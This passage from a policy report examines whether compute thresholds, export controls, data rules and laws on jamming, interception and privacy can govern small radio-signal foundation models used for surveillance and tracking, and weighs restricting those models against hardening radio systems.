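Governments have often decided which models to regulate by their size or the computation used to train them. NIST's glossary still lists the former US definition of a *dual-use foundation model*, which covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety. It gives three examples: helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. These are only examples, so a large enough model that helped someone block emergency radio might also have qualified. The largest Radio-FM is too small, and would have to be almost 90 times bigger to reach even ten billion parameters.

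Thresholds based on computation miss it by much more. Zhou and colleagues pretrained Radio-FM on 20.15 million recordings and passed through them ten times. The largest version needs 26.26 billion operations to process one recording of 1,024 I/Q samples. Training takes roughly three times as much work as running the model, because the software must also calculate how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore about

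$$(20.15 \times 10^{6}) \times 10 \times (26.26 \times 10^{9}) \times 3 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, about 600,000 times as many.

This is a rough estimate. It treats every recording as 1,024 samples long, although the average is about 590, and it ignores the saving from hiding 60 per cent of each recording from the encoder. Both simplifications make the estimate too high. But published counts often treat a multiplication and an addition as one operation, which could make the estimate too low by a factor of two. It also leaves out failed runs and the four smaller versions. Even if the true figure for Radio-FM were ten times higher, it would still be about 60,000 times below the EU threshold.

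Lowering the threshold enough to cover Radio-FM would mean that much ordinary university research needed approval. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024, *Mind the Gap*). The same threshold for radio models would still be about 6,000 times too high to cover Radio-FM. A threshold low enough to do so would cover any model that takes more than about two days to train on a single Nvidia A100 running at a third of its top speed.

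A radio model built on a language model has a larger computation total because the language model's training is included. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the four-billion-parameter version that MERLIN uses took about $9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. This is below the EU threshold but more than 50,000 times the total for Radio-FM, even though almost none of the computation involved radio.

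Radio models are also hard to monitor from abroad because they are small. Hickey (2024) asks in *The GPT Dilemma* how one state could tell whether another is developing foundation models for civilian or military purposes. Data, algorithms and computing power can all serve either purpose, but Hickey considers computing power the most promising way to tell the two purposes apart. Monitoring computing power may work for models that need huge data centres, but it won't work for a model that one processor can train in a few days.

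A rule could instead depend on a tested ability, such as recognising individual phones on new days and with new receivers, with few false matches. Someone would have to run the tests, and developers might dispute the results, but the rule would cover small models that have the ability.

### Exports of equipment, software and research

Export law already classifies radio equipment largely by what it does. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of military and dual-use items, which each member controls under its own laws. The dual-use list includes equipment for intercepting mobile phone signals, some selective jammers for mobile networks, and direction finders that can locate very brief transmissions. Jammers designed for military use are on a separate munitions list. China, where many of the published radio models come from, is not a member, so the lists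 do not bind it.

The United States and the EU both follow the dual-use list but add rules of their own.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Listed equipment | Wassenaar's items, plus devices mainly useful for secret interception | Wassenaar's items |
| Unlisted items | May need a licence for certain buyers, or for some military and intelligence uses | May need a licence if they are surveillance items likely to serve repression, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo |
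| Software | Covered if specially designed or modified for listed equipment | Covered if specially designed or modified for listed equipment |
| Published research | Generally exempt | Generally exempt |

The export-control test for software probably does not cover a general radio encoder, because its developers trained it to fill gaps in recordings, not to operate an interceptor. A version that a company has fine-tuned for a listed interceptor and sells with it is much more likely to need a licence. Export controls therefore cover finished products better than they cover the general models behind them, and a foreign buyer can download the encoder and fine-tune it.

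The exemption for published research makes this gap larger. The dual-use rules generally stop applying to weights once a developer puts them on a public website, but sending a controlled file privately to one foreign customer may require a licence. The exemption still serves a good purpose, because without it researchers might need permission to publish ordinary papers on interference or discuss them with foreign colleagues. Munitions rules are less permissive and may require a developer working on a military jammer to get approval before publishing.

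### US controls on weights, chips and Chinese institutions

The United States had a specific export control on model weights for almost two years but never enforced it. The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, when the Government Accountability Office found that the announcement also counted as a rule and that the department should have submitted it to Congress.

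The uncertainty ended on 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. This rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, formally rescinded the old one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the change removed the export category for model weights.

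The old control would not have covered radio models anyway. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, another law firm, notes that it exempted open weights and covered closed models only if their training used more than $10^{26}$ operations. That threshold is about six million times the estimate for Radio-FM.

The new rule covers computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad. A data centre needs a licence to use advanced American chips for these customers if it supplies more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of combined chip speed. An A100 counts for about 5,000 units, so the limit is about 2,400 A100s. MERLIN's developers used eight A100s, and PReD's used 16.

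The United States also restricts exports to organisations on its Entity List. Officials added the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a contributor to both models, in February 2015, according to *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a Commerce Department notice. The university had used American components in supercomputers that officials believed supported nuclear explosive activities. Tianjin University, another contributor to MERLIN, joined the list in December 2020 and was still listed in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Part 744—Control Policy*, the online text of the regulations. Its entry covers every item subject to the Commerce Department's export rules, and officials refuse licences by default.

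Controls are harder to apply to China Electronics Technology Group. The United States has listed several of the group's research institutes, but a listing does not automatically cover sister institutes, such as the artificial intelligence institute that contributed to MERLIN and Radio-FM. A 2025 rule would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends that rule until 10 January 2027. A licensing officer should therefore check the buyer's exact name and, if the suspension ends, who owns the buyer.

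These listings do not stop the institutions from publishing models or from downloading what others publish. NUDT had been on the list for 11 years when MERLIN and PReD appeared, though the listing may have slowed projects that needed more hardware. Listing an institution can also obstruct harmless work, because a researcher at Tianjin University who studies interference with air traffic control faces the same presumption of refusal as a colleague working on weapons.

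### Recordings and fingerprint databases

Restricting recordings would do little to stop someone training a model to recognise common signals, because software can simulate them. Shen and colleagues relied mostly on simulated signals for MERLIN, and Zhou and colleagues used TorchSig, a free software toolkit, to generate 1.3 million of Radio-FM's pretraining examples.

Shen and colleagues say public datasets that pair radio signals with text are extremely scarce, partly because of confidentiality. They filled much of the gap with simulated data, but a simulator can't reproduce a foreign radar's signals if its developers have never recorded them. Access to real recordings may therefore matter most for the rare signals that interest armed forces. Restricting these recordings would also slow outside checks on civilian models.

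Data controls have more effect on tracking. An observer needs examples of a target's phone signal or walk to recognise the target again, and a database that links fingerprints to names turns an anonymous match into an identification. A network operator that stores fingerprints to detect impostors therefore creates a risk even if it never intends to track anyone. A thief could use the database with a different model, and a phone's owner can't change its hardware fingerprint as they could change a password.

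The operator could keep names separate from fingerprints, delete old records and allow access only for checking claimed identities. These precautions would still allow the defensive use. Researchers can avoid much of the risk by recording laboratory devices that send random data, as Hanna and colleagues did for WiSig. If they record the public, they could let outsiders run tests on a secure server without copying the data.

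Since April 2025, the US Justice Department has restricted transfers of bulk sensitive data about Americans to China and five other countries. The rule's definition of biometric data includes gait, so it could cover a large database for recognising people by how they walk. Khlaaf and colleagues observe that the executive order behind the rule does not extend to AI models trained on such data. A company might then be unable to sell the recordings but free to sell a model trained on them.

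### Has policy neglected surveillance and targeting?

Khlaaf and colleagues, of the AI Now Institute and the messaging organisation Signal, argue that regulators have concentrated on the wrong military risks. They say fear that AI might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons led to compute thresholds and proposals to withhold weights, while armed forces were already using AI for surveillance and for choosing targets. They say the use of unreliable personal data by Lavender and two other Israeli systems contributed to a large civilian death toll in Gaza, but acknowledge that these systems were not foundation models.

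Compute thresholds miss such uses because a narrow model can work well for one military purpose. Khlaaf and colleagues also think withholding weights is futile, because attackers can copy a model or extract its training data by querying it. They think controls should focus on training data. Among other measures, they recommend removing personal data from the training of commercial foundation models, limiting the flow of that data, and keeping records that let a military trace where its systems' data and components came from.

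Radio models support the criticism of the thresholds. None of the three examples in the former US definition of a dual-use foundation model concerns surveillance, and the published radio models are far too small to fall under the rules that followed.

Khlaaf and colleagues' proposal to remove personal data only partly suits radio models. They were writing about commercial models that learn from data people leave online, whereas a radio model can learn to recognise a radar from simulated signals that contain no personal data. Removing personal data could make it harder to track phones and people, but it would barely affect a military that wants to find ships or air defences.

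Secrecy is an unreliable control on general recognition models, because radio models are small, much of the data is already public, and a capable group could rebuild them. The same facts are often cited against restrictions of any kind, but they are a weaker argument against rules on personal databases. A regulator can forbid a shop to keep radio fingerprints of its customers' phones without removing every copy of a model from the internet. Hosted access is still useful even if a model can be copied, because copying takes time and skill and the copy may be less accurate than the original.

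### Laws against jamming, interception and tracking

Laws on use apply regardless of what software someone has, so they place little burden on model developers. How well they work depends on whether the authorities can detect offences and are willing to punish them.

The US Communications Act forbids deliberate interference with authorised radio communications, and federal rules prohibit selling jammers to the public. Many other countries have similar bans. Customs officers can seize the equipment and investigators can trace the transmissions, but the bans are much less effective against states. The ITU's constitution leaves its members free to run their own military radio installations, although it asks them to avoid harmful interference as far as possible. The bans are a modest burden on researchers, who may need a shielded room or official permission for experiments that others could do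 on a laptop.

US federal wiretap law generally allows people to listen to radio communications that are readily accessible to the public, including many from ships and aircraft. Signals do not count as readily accessible if they are encrypted or if their senders have kept essential details of the modulation secret to preserve privacy. Someone who uses a model to work out those details and then reads the messages could therefore be breaking the law, even if the messages are unencrypted.

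The law protects transmission patterns less than message content. The main wiretap offence concerns content, and a system like Crosshair identifies the app a phone is using without reading any. A separate US law restricts the collection of addressing and signalling information, but it's unclear how it would apply to the patterns of a phone's transmissions. Enforcement is also difficult because victims can't tell when someone is using a receiver to listen. The law probably deters a company with a reputation to protect more than it deters a private eavesdropper.

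Privacy law is better suited to tracking. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information that singles out someone's phone can be personal data even if no name is attached. An employer who tracks staff phones by their hardware fingerprints would need a legal justification and would normally have to tell the staff. The regulation gives extra protection to biometric data, such as a record of someone's walk, when an organisation uses it to identify people. A hardware fingerprint probably doesn't get this protection because it describes a device, although it could reveal the same movements.

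The GDPR does not cover purely household activities or national security. A stalker may still be committing a crime under other laws, but a security service may have broad legal powers to track people. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state laws vary. Illinois has a strict biometric law that covers faces, voices and fingerprints but does not list gait. Privacy law protects people most from companies in places where regulators enforce it, and least from governments that exempt themselves.

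### Restricting models or hardening radio systems

Governments can also make radio systems harder to attack. Operators can turn on the encryption that 5G equipment already supports. Airlines can keep navigation aids that work without satellites, and phone makers can reduce the information that their devices reveal. These measures protect against attackers who use older tools as well as those who use a new model, and they do not require anyone to decide who may do research.

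Whether restricting a model or hardening its potential targets prevents more harm depends partly on uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what attackers can already do. Suppose attackers succeed 100 times a year without a new model and would succeed 110 times if all of them had it. Keeping the model from half of them would prevent five attacks a year, assuming they all benefit equally. Hardening that stops a fifth of all attacks would prevent 22. If the model instead raised the number of successful attacks to 300, restriction would prevent 100 and hardening 60. Restriction is more attractive when a model adds a great deal and others can't easily rebuild it. Hardening is clearly the better choice against jamming of satellite navigation, where signal recognition adds almost nothing.

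Hardening also has drawbacks. Airlines are slow to replace certified receivers, and people with old phones may never get the protection. Hiding a phone's hardware fingerprint would protect its owner from tracking, but it would also stop the network from using that fingerprint to detect impostors.

The organisations that would pay for hardening often do not suffer the harm themselves. A phone maker gains little from protecting a stranger against a shop's receivers, so it may not act unless customers or regulators insist. Regulators can do so through equipment standards. Since August 2025, the EU has required many internet-connected radio products to include safeguards for networks, personal data and privacy. The requirements do not mention hardware fingerprints, but regulators could add a test for them once a practical defence exists.
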